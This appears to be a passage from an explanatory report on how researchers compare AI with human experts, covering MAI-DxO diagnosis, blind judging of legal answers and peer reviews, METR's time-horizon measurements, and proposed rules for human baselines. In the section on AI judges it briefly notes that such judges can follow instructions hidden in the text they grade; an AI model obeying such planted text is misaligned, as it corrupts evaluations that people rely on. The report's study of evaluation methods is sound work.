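The models' training data may also have included the journal's cases, despite its paywall. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases until they had finished designing MAI-DxO, and most of those were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the 248 older cases, which is good evidence that the 2025 lead didn't come from memorized cases.

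Researchers have to repeat this check with newer models, because cases from 2024 and 2025 that were new to o3 may not be new to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. With the simple prompt, though, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 on the difficult cases, which would be surprising if it had just seen more of the answers in training. Memorization also probably doesn't explain the 80% result on emergency cases, since hospital records are less likely than journal articles to end up in training data.

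### Better than a lone generalist

Of the three kinds of claim that AI exceeds humans, the two studies best support a narrow version of the one about equal conditions. On written cases, MAI-DxO names the disease much more often than a generalist working alone, even one who can consult textbooks and the internet. Its lead of 33 to 47 points is too large for typing or a few marking errors to explain.

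Microsoft would need a much stronger baseline to show that it has achieved its goal of medical superintelligence. Сизов reports that the company defines this as outperforming the strongest human-led health systems in reasoning and coordination at every stage of care. Neither study tested a health system, and a generalist working alone with a search engine is a weak substitute for one.

In some places, however, a lone generalist is the realistic alternative. Nori and colleagues mention remote and under-resourced clinics, which may have no specialist to refer patients to. The 2025 result is less convincing there than it first appears, because the simulation supplied any test the player ordered, and a clinic without a specialist may also lack a scanner. Limiting both sides to the tests such a clinic has would be an easy change to the simulation and would make the comparison much more useful.

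Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will use real patients. Сизов reports that they will receive normal care, including specialist consultations, and that those who consent will also interact with MAI-DxO. The researchers will then compare its recommendations with the physicians'. Because the study will use real patients instead of written cases, and physicians who can consult specialists instead of generalists working alone, it should be a far better test of AI against medical practice. But the physicians will still decide the treatment, so the study can't show whether patients would do better if their doctors followed the AI's advice. Testing that would require a trial in which some doctors receive the advice and others don't.

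## Expert writing judged blind: legal answers and peer reviews

There are many good ways to explain a point of contract law or review a research paper, whereas a diagnosis is usually right or wrong. Researchers who compare people with AI on such writing often put two texts side by side, hide who wrote them and ask experts which is better. In two studies from 2026, the judges mostly preferred the AI's text. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compared short answers to students' questions, and *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews of unpublished papers. The human writers worked under very different conditions.

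| | Legal answers | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 16 contracts professors at 14 US law schools | Outside experts chosen by specialists in the field |
| Human texts | 153 answers to 40 questions | 134 reviews of 124 papers, from 2019 to 2026 |
| Instructions | Be concise and avoid research | Read the whole paper, and be comprehensive and constructive |
| Time and pay | About three minutes per answer | Good pay and the prospect of more work |
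| Length asked of people | Short enough to write in three minutes | At least 1.5 to 2 pages |
| Length asked of AI | 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90 | Same guidelines as people |
| Judges | The same professors, never judging their own answers | GPT-5.5, plus three former journal editors on ten pairs |
| Judges preferred AI | 75% of the time | Almost always (GPT-5.5), 87% of the time (editors) |

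### Three minutes for a legal answer

The 16 professors all taught from the same casebook. Each submitted questions of the kind students ask after class, and Salinas and colleagues picked 40. In one, someone offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I REVOKE!" when the swimmers are halfway there. Can the winner still claim the prize? Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written.

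The AI answers came from two Google products, the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the casebook. Salinas and colleagues based the AI's word range on sample answers that the professors had submitted with their questions. The middle half of those samples ran from 50 to 108 words, and the average was about 90. The lengths match only roughly, because a quarter of the samples were shorter than the AI's minimum and the professors wrote the judged answers later. Writing 90 words in three minutes means 30 words a minute, including thinking time.

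As judges, the professors chose which answer they would rather give a student, considering clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching. They compared 2,918 pairs, some with two AI answers. When a pair had one answer from a professor and one from an AI, they preferred the AI's 75% of the time. They also flagged an average of 12.1% of professors' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of AI answers.

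The weakest professor won only 3% of comparisons with AI, and the strongest won 51%. The share of a professor's answers flagged as harmful ranged from 1% to 40%. A statistical ranking of the professors and AI systems together put the strongest professor between Gemini and NotebookLM. So the AI systems were much better than the average professor at this task, but about level with the best.

The ban on research may explain some of the harmful answers, since a professor who misremembers a case can normally look it up. Salinas and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 14 answers on subjects that the professors didn't teach or had needed to look up, and the results barely changed. Unfamiliar topics therefore weren't the main problem, but the reanalysis doesn't show how much ten minutes and a casebook would have helped. Three minutes is a realistic limit for a professor with students waiting,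 but answers written under that limit are poor evidence of how well professors can explain the law.

The sample was probably not weak. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, but 38% of those 16 taught at the country's top 14 law schools, compared with 22% of all those invited.

### Well-paid peer reviews

To compare AI with people at their best, King and Worthington used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a paper before they submit it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. Former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen. Journals mostly rely on unpaid referees who fit the work around their jobs, so the rapidPeer reviews are a much stronger baseline than ordinary peer review.

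Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one review of each paper from the anonymised manuscript and the guidelines that the human reviewers had received. It wrote another with a custom prompt and web access, searching an average of 12.4 times per review. The comparison was imperfect because human reviewers could open supplementary files and Claude's training data may have included research published after the human reviewer had finished.

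King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the measure. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and had about a third the rate of incorrect claims. A rate is the right measure here, but an author also has to deal with the total number of errors, and a review with three times as many claims and a third the error rate would contain just as many.

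Most of the verdicts came from an AI judge. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the three former editors, who didn't know that an AI had written one review in each pair, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. This is weaker evidence than 30 independent judgments would be, because all three editors judged the same ten pairs. The human reviews received only four votes, so they won a majority in at most two pairs, and the AI won at least eight. A fair coin would land heads eight or more times in ten about 5% of the time, so the editors' verdict is good support for the AI judge's but would be fairly weak by itself.

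Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, passes on several objections from other researchers. An AI wrote the criteria for comparing reviews, and nobody checked them against criteria written by people. There were also signs that the editors weren't specialists in the papers' subjects, and few of the papers were qualitative. The complaint about criteria mainly affects the scores for separate areas, such as methods or framing, because the judges also made an overall choice. The complaint about expertise is more serious, because a review can look thorough to an outsider while missing the one problem that a specialist would spot immediately. Erz still thinks AI is excellent at reviewing papers and uses it on his own drafts.

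Journals also usually ask two or three people to review a paper. King and Worthington cite research showing that reviewers often disagree, which suggests that a second reviewer would raise points the first missed. They compared one human review with one AI review, so their results don't show that AI would beat the set of reviews an editor normally receives, though an editor could easily ask for several AI reviews too.

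### Why judges may prefer the longer text

The best-known blind comparison of this kind is a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to patients' questions on an online forum over physicians' replies. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample and got the same result for both quality and empathy. It also recorded differences between the replies, nearly all of which take extra words: the chatbot's had more reassurance, more praise for seeking help, more medical information and a clearer structure, and they seemed less hurried.

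A busy physician may know what to say but not have time to write it. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and scored 3.96 for satisfaction, while clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and scored 3.05. Longer replies from clinicians tended to score higher, but length made no significant difference to the AI replies' scores, perhaps because even the short ones were long enough.

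Some short replies are also meant to gather information before giving advice. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that physicians often began by asking the patient a series of questions, whereas chatbots listed possible explanations. Asking questions first may be better medicine, but it looks unhelpful to a judge who sees only one reply.

A longer text has more chances to mention what the judge is looking for, and a judge who can't check every statement may give credit for all of them. Headings and lists also help by making points easy to find, especially when the judge is in a hurry. Salinas and colleagues asked each professor to judge 150 pairs in about two hours, or 48 seconds per pair. Reading two 90-word answers takes about 45 seconds at 240 words a minute. The professors didn't have to read everything afresh, because they saw all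 the pairs for one question together and answers recurred, but they still had little time to think about each choice.

Layout probably mattered little in the law study, because the prompts banned bullet points and the researchers standardised the formatting. But length was the strongest predictor of which answer won among the seven text features that Salinas and colleagues measured. An answer that was longer than its rival by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between answers, had about 1.9 times the odds of winning.

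Longer answers don't always win, though. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, physicians outperformed ChatGPT with shorter answers (a median of 77 words against 186). The evaluators recognised almost every AI answer, so the comparison wasn't effectively blind and they may have favoured the physicians. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* found that evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers about bowel disease 48.4% of the time, no different from an even split, although they rated its answers as more complete.

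### Limits, adjustments and separate points

The simplest way to deal with length is to give people and AI the same word limit. This stops the AI from winning just by writing more, but it doesn't make the texts equally long. A model can easily fill 108 words, while a professor with three minutes may stop at 50, so testers would also have to give people enough time to use the full limit. A limit can also change the task. A peer reviewer who has found 20 real problems but has room for five must decide which matter most. That is a useful skill, but it doesn't give authors the comprehensive comments some of them ask for.

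Researchers can instead let both sides write freely and adjust the results for length afterwards. The trouble is that this can remove real merit. Suppose that every correct point takes 30 words and that a judge gives one mark per correct point, paying no attention to length. People write 60 words and make two correct points, while the AI writes 120 words and makes four. Within each group, too, every extra 30 words brings one more correct point and one more mark. A statistical adjustment would then give

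AI's lead in marks = 4 − 2 = 2

lead that length predicts = (120 − 60) ÷ 30 = 2

lead after adjustment = 2 − 2 = 0

The adjusted result is a tie, although the AI's answers contained twice as much correct law and the judge wasn't biased. Suppose instead that the extra words are padding and the judge gives a mark for every 30 words regardless of content. The lengths, marks and adjusted result would be the same, but this time a tie would be correct. The adjustment can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only lengths and marks. Someone has to check whether the extra words are padding, or add padding to some answers and see whether their marks go up.

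Whether to adjust for length depends on the claim. Adjusting makes sense if the claim is that AI writes better answers of a given length, as in the persuasion study that held the AI to human message lengths. It makes less sense if the claim is that AI gives students more useful answers, unless the extra length wastes their time.

Adjusting for length also requires human and AI texts of similar length. In the study of patient messages, a clinician's reply two standard deviations longer than average would have had about 650 characters, and an AI reply two standard deviations shorter than average would have had about 690. With so little overlap, the adjustment would mostly be a guess about how clinicians would have scored if they had written much more.

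Salinas and colleagues used length and six other features to predict how often the AI should win, and the AI won more often than predicted. This is fairly good evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. If the AI's answers were both longer and better, the calculation would have counted some of their quality as an effect of length, so the remaining lead may understate the AI's advantage. That lead could still partly reflect qualities of style that the seven features missed.

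King and Worthington also compared only pairs of reviews of similar length, and Turner reports that the AI kept its advantage. Matching reviews this way is simpler than adjusting for length, and it doesn't require guessing how one side's reviews would fare at lengths it never wrote. But the matched pairs may be unusual. If AI reviews are generally longer, the pairs will tend to include the most thorough human reviewers, which would make this a demanding test for the AI.

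Experts can also score each point separately, so that padding doesn't raise the score. The developers of CMU Paper Reviewer, an AI reviewing tool from Carnegie Mellon University, had scientists judge each criticism in a review individually. Evaluators must still decide how to combine the scores. The developers compared their tool with two others on 78 papers, measuring each tool's precision, roughly the share of its points that were good. Multiplying precision by the average number of points per review gives an estimate of the number of good points per review.

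| | Points per review | Precision | Good points per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | About 4.5 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | About 6.6 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | About 10.7 |

CMU Paper Reviewer ranks first on precision but last on the number of good points. An author with plenty of time might accept OpenAIReview's eight bad points to get its ten or eleven good ones, but a busy editor might not. Counting good points again rewards length, and precision rewards a reviewer who raises only the safest objections. Neither measure shows whether a review found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper, unless the experts also weight each point by its importance. In legal answers, clarity matters too, because four correct statements in a confusing order may teach a student less than two clear ones.

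### AI judges

An AI judge can compare far more texts than people can, and more consistently. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that when 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, one professor's grades had a correlation of only 0.58 with the others', where 1 would be perfect agreement. It also lists known faults of AI judges, including favoring long answers and following instructions hidden in the text they are grading.

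AI judges may also favour AI writing. Salinas and colleagues cite research showing that these judges tend to prefer text by models from their own family. A judge with that bias could exaggerate the winner's lead or pick the wrong winner.

King and Worthington avoided the most direct form of this problem by having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge reviews by Anthropic's Claude. They acknowledge, however, that models can also be biased toward text by other companies' models. To test for this, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews still won, so phrasing alone is unlikely to explain the result. The test can't rule out that Claude and GPT-5.5 emphasize the same kinds of problem. If both tend to ask for another statistical check, and an experienced editor cares more about whether the question was worth studying, rewording the human reviews won't remove the AI's advantage.

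As a further precaution, they had GPT-5.5 choose which areas were relevant to each paper before it saw the reviews. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and that a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. This guards against favouring whichever text comes first. GPT-5.5 initially made its overall choice without seeing the paper, so it could have rewarded confident but false criticisms. When King and Worthington gave it the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

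A win rate of almost 100% isn't necessarily suspicious, though Erz finds it so. A perfectly consistent judge would choose the better review every time, even if it were only slightly better. For the same reason, the win rate doesn't show that the AI reviews were far better. The editors' lower figure of 87% could mean that GPT-5.5 is somewhat biased towards AI reviews, or just that people judge less consistently.

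Salinas and colleagues first tested their AI judge, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, on 754 pairs that the professors had already judged. It agreed with the majority about as often as the professor who did so most often. They then used it for 42,652 further comparisons, in which all the AI systems, none of them Meta's, beat the average professor, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. The check shows that Maverick's choices resemble the professors', but it would not reveal a weakness they shared, such as being too easily impressed by length.

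Such checks are worth doing because human and AI judges can differ widely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam far more generously than human examiners did, especially for logic and the use of legal provisions. GPT-4o didn't grade human answers in that study, so the result doesn't show that it favors AI. A judge that is equally generous to everyone will still pick the right winner, but its grades aren't a reliable guide to whether an answer deserves to pass.

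The authors who receive a peer review may be its most useful judges. King and Worthington didn't measure whether either kind of review led to better papers. RapidPeer already surveys authors a week after they get their review, so it could send future authors both kinds of review, unlabelled, and later ask which comments they had acted on. Independent specialists could then compare the revised papers with the originals.

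## Software and research tasks: how long people are given

The law professors had about three minutes per answer, and nobody tested whether thirty minutes would have let them catch up with the AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared people and AI at several time budgets and found that which side scored higher depended on the time allowed. In its 2024 RE-Bench study, by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues, AI agents (models that can run code and act on the results) scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

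### Seven research tasks

RE-Bench has seven machine-learning tasks that should each take an expert about eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes all seven. In one, the solver speeds up a script that trains a language model. In another, the solver gets a model whose internal table of words has been scrambled and has to recover as much of the model's performance as possible. In a third, the solver builds a text-predicting model that uses no division or exponentiation.

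Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, aiming for the best score they could get. METR let the experts use AI tools, so the scores may overstate what people could do without AI.

The agents started fast because they could write and test a solution within minutes, while an expert might spend the first hour or two reading the code. But the agents gained less from extra time than the experts did. In an example with invented numbers, an agent scores 0.4 after two hours and gains 0.1 each time its budget doubles, while an expert scores 0.1 and gains 0.3 with each doubling. The agent still leads by 0.5 to 0.4 after four hours, but the expert overtakes it at a little under six hours and leads by 0.7 to 0.6 after eight. A tester who stopped at two hours would report that the agent scored four times as high as the expert, and would miss the expert's later lead.

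The longer budgets covered several separate attempts, and only the best counted. Because each attempt started from scratch, the agents couldn't build on their earlier work, which probably helps explain why their gains faded. The human figure at 32 hours also combines separate eight-hour attempts, somewhat as the ARC-AGI panel pooled its members' answers, so it doesn't show what one expert would achieve in four days.

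The experts' lead at eight hours didn't last. METR (2026), in a March note on its statistical methods, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed four of the RE-Bench tasks in 86 to 100% of its runs. The pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The tasks are public, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. Opus 4.6 could therefore reliably match what an average expert does in a working day on these four tasks. These results don't show whether it could match the best expert, or an average one given a month.

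### From human time to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used human time differently, as a measure of how hard a task is. Their time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. They calculated it from 170 tasks, which ranged from picking out the file most likely to contain a password to software projects of up to 30 hours. The method has four steps:

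1. Skilled people attempt each task, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.)
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's success rate from the task's length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

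The curve is a logistic function:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, this simplifies to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Suppose that the best-fitting curve for some model has h = 60 minutes and β = 1. Its predicted success rates are then

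15-minute task: 1 ÷ (1 + 15 ÷ 60) = 80%

60-minute task: 1 ÷ (1 + 60 ÷ 60) = 50%

240-minute task: 1 ÷ (1 + 240 ÷ 60) = 20%

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of an hour would therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months.

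METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself, as is often assumed. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

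The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

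### Who the people were, and what they knew

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. On most tasks they worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating.

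They were skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A "ten-minute task" may therefore contain only a few minutes of real work. This could partly explain the flat stretch that Fithian found, since time spent on instructions is a poor measure of how hard the task itself is.

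Unfamiliar code slows people down far more than unfamiliar instructions do. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. The agents failed in all of about 30 runs at adding simple comments to ten files, a job that took maintainers less than five minutes.

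If the same ratio held everywhere, a two-hour horizon in contractor time would be 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. That is a rough conversion from a handful of problems, and the difference is probably smaller on METR's main tasks, which METR designed to need little background knowledge. METR accepts the criticism that contractors take longer than maintainers, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could complete in two hours. That is a good baseline for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, but a poor one for a company whose own engineers know the code.

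In a January update of its task suite, METR (2026) reports measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. According to the March note, 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of about four. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally.

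Noise like this probably makes the best models look better than they are, because the tasks with the longest ratings are likely to include many overestimates. METR tried a correction that lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

### Leaving out the failures

Another problem pushes the estimates the other way. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR used only successful times to set task lengths. Suppose that ten people try a task. Two finish in one hour, two in two hours and two in four hours, and the other four give up. The geometric mean of the six successful times is

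(1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4)^(1/6) = 2 hours

If the four who gave up would have needed 16 hours each, the figure for all ten people would be

(1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 16⁴)^(1/10) ≈ 4.6 hours

Leaving out the failures makes the AI look worse, because a model that passes tasks like this one half the time would get a horizon of about two hours when the correct figure is 4.6. The size of this bias depends on why people failed. If the four who failed gave up because they were bored, and would otherwise have finished in about two hours, the figure for all ten people is still two hours.

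Kwa and colleagues think people failed for several reasons. Some didn't know enough about the subject, and others may have got bored or been interrupted. The pay scheme, much as ARC-AGI-2's did, also rewarded people for guessing or for giving up early and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more. They accept that using only successful attempts tends to understate the models' ability, especially on long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time.

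ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The trend could still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because those tasks' time ratings would then be too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

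The comparison also counts models' failures but excludes people's. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for the people in the same way as for the models and got about 1.5 hours, even though METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, o3 had already passed them, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that models should be compared with how often people actually succeed, instead of with a fixed success rate. If 30% of people succeed at a 16-hour task and a model succeeds in 40% of its attempts, the model outperforms people, but the task is still beyond its 50% time horizon. METR replied that people had poor incentives to finish long tasks, which made their success rates artificially low.

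METR is probably right that 1.5 hours understates what these professionals can do, since many would surely have persisted if they had stood to lose more by giving up. But METR chose these weak incentives, and we still don't know how long the human horizon would be under better ones. Measuring it would require paying people enough to keep going on long tasks and counting every failure. Without that, o3's longer horizon shows only that it did better than these contractors under this pay scheme, not that it exceeds skilled programmers.

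### Where models now match the people tested

By early 2026, the leading models far surpassed o3. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and on the four RE-Bench tasks it usually matched or beat the average score of the people tested.

That comparison of scores is better evidence for a claim that AI exceeds humans than the 12-hour figure, because it doesn't require converting difficulty into hours. It still applies only to people with the preparation, pay and time METR gave them.

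Models did worse on work that requires judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November tests of public models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in this update and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

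The split matters because time horizons are easiest to measure on the kind of work that AI developers find easiest to train for. For example, a program that checks whether code runs faster can both score a test and supply the reward in training. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, although performance on both was improving at a similar rate.

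Timing people also takes more labor as tasks get longer. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of specialists' work. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier tasks. Harder tasks extend the range, but testers will probably have to estimate many of the human times, which is noisier than measuring them.

### What equal time means

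Giving people and AI the same number of hours doesn't settle what equal conditions are, because models work faster and can run as many copies at once. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert costs $100 an hour and has eight hours for a task, while one AI attempt takes half an hour, costs $20 and has an independent 5% chance of success. A single copy of the AI could make 16 attempts in eight hours, with a 56% chance that at least one succeeds. Spending the expert's $800 on AI would pay for 40 attempts and raise that chance to 87%.

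| What is equal | AI attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1 | 5% |
| Clock time, with attempts one after another | 16 | 56% |
| Cost ($800) | 40 | 87% |

With enough computers, the AI could make all 40 attempts in the first half hour. This helps only if there is a way to recognise the successful one. A test suite can do that for code, but an expert would have to read 40 research proposals, and the cost should include the expert's time.

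A company deciding whom to pay would naturally compare people and AI at equal cost, but clock time matters more if a server is down. Neither is obviously the right thing to equalise when testing a claim about ability. An expert with eight hours tries ideas, sees them fail and starts again, so limiting the AI to one attempt is not clearly fair. As with typing speed in the persuasion studies, the tester has to decide whether an advantage is part of the ability being tested.

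Alarifi and Alam (2026) are unusually open about such differences in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*. They tested GPT-5.5 on three problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, and compared its scores with the official human results.

| | Contestants | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five hours, shared across three problems | One response, at medium reasoning effort |
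| Submissions per problem | Up to 50 | One |
| Feedback | Results for each part of the problem after every submission | None |
| Score | Best result on each part, added together | Result of the single submission |

The average contestant scored between 36 and 39 out of 100 on each problem. GPT-5.5 averaged 67 on a problem from 2022, 31 on one from 2024 and 25 on one from 2025. Each contestant's score combines the best parts of up to 50 submissions, while GPT-5.5's is an average of 81 separate first tries. Its lower scores on the 2024 and 2025 problems are therefore weak evidence that it is the worse programmer. According to Alarifi and Alam, OpenAI reported that an older model, o3, performed at gold-medal level at the 2024 contest, which also suggests that a single submission without feedback understates what such models can do.

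GPT-5.5 won on the 2022 problem despite these handicaps, but solutions to that problem had been online the longest, so the model may have seen them in training. Its average score on the problem ranged from 58 to 79 depending on which of nine prompt styles was used, and the highest was slightly above the gold medallists' average of 77. Picking the best of nine prompts after seeing the results inflates the AI's score, though the contestants' scoring rule also kept their best work.

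People increasingly work with AI, which makes it harder to define how long a task takes a person. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script, the same kind of task as in RE-Bench. Each used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. If testers let people use AI, as RE-Bench did, a new model can turn an "eight-hour task" into a four-hour one without any change in the people or the task.

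## Proposed rules for running and reporting a human baseline

Researchers have started to write general rules for choices that testers used to make case by case, such as how long people get and whether they may use AI. These rules differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, would test a representative sample of adults under the same conditions as the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting how AI models do on tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. It notes that people may need extra time, tools and pay to perform at their best.

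### Equal conditions or best conditions

STREAM covers how evaluators report a baseline, not how they run it. To earn full credit, a report must state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and motivated, what resources they had, and how much time they were allowed and actually spent on a typical question. It must also disclose important differences from the AI's test. A weak baseline can still earn full credit if readers can see from the report that it is weak.

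McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical study of 15 specialists with PhDs. The specialists get eight hours, a limit based on a pilot with three other experts. They may use the internet but not AI tools, and they earn $200 an hour, plus up to $200 for a high score. These conditions are close to the best for people, regardless of the AI's conditions.

The two approaches conflict when a test suits one side better. Suppose a model receives its questions as a plain text file and must answer in a strict format. Giving people the same file satisfies the equal-conditions rule, but some of them will lose points through formatting mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues observe that tests designed for models may need a friendlier interface for people, and they accept the change if the report mentions it. The friendlier interface is right for a claim about underlying capacity, while the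 plain file is right for a claim about results under equal conditions, though few people outside the study will have to work that way. For a claim about real use, neither rule is quite right, because people should have whatever they normally have at work.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* doesn't say how much time people should get. It sensibly measures response speed separately, but a tester still has to set a time limit.

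The proposals also differ on whom to test. A model could beat 99% of a representative sample of adults at virology and still know less than every virologist. STREAM focuses mainly on experts, because many evaluators treat expert performance as the threshold for high competence. A representative sample suits claims about people in general, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* would use one to calculate what percentage of people a system outperforms, which is more informative than saying that it beat the average. But the percentage also depends on the test conditions. If an hour's practice would raise most people's scores by 20 points, a system that outperforms 99% of unpractised people might outperform only about half of those who had practised.

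Humans and AI models should be scored by the same graders using the same criteria, but if the claim is about capacity, each side can have the instructions that suit it best. This rule adapts advice from a 2026 document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. *Best Practice* says that scoring should always be comparable, but that how far testers standardise prompts and settings should depend on their goal. A prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The document is about automated tests of models and says little about human baselines, except that they should be "statistically robust", but the same reasoning applies to people.

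The network also tells testers to adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. The equivalent for a human baseline is to let people practise on questions that don't appear in the test.

### When participants use AI

A participant with internet access usually has access to AI as well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments on how AI affects human performance, points out that many thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities don't specify whether the human baseline is AI-assisted. Researchers can ban AI use, try to detect it, or allow it.

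#### Banning and detecting it

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 online participants about drones and privacy in summer 2025. They suspected 8% of the participants on Prolific of using AI to write their answers, compared with 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online work.

Cheating on that scale could make a real AI lead look much smaller. Suppose that people average 60 points, the AI scores 80, and everyone who cheats submits the AI's answers. If 8% cheat, the human average rises to 61.6 and the AI's lead falls from 20 points to 18.4. If 84% cheat, the lead falls to about 3. In practice, cheating could raise or lower the human average. Suspected AI users did worse than others on Xu and Malkin's reading-comprehension question, perhaps because they clicked carelessly through the questions they didn't give to AI.

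Asking people on Prolific not to use AI reduced suspected use from four people in 50 to none. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but asking takes almost no effort. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. A paste ban like the one in the persuasion contest therefore can't guarantee an AI-free baseline, although it might work better with more motivated participants.

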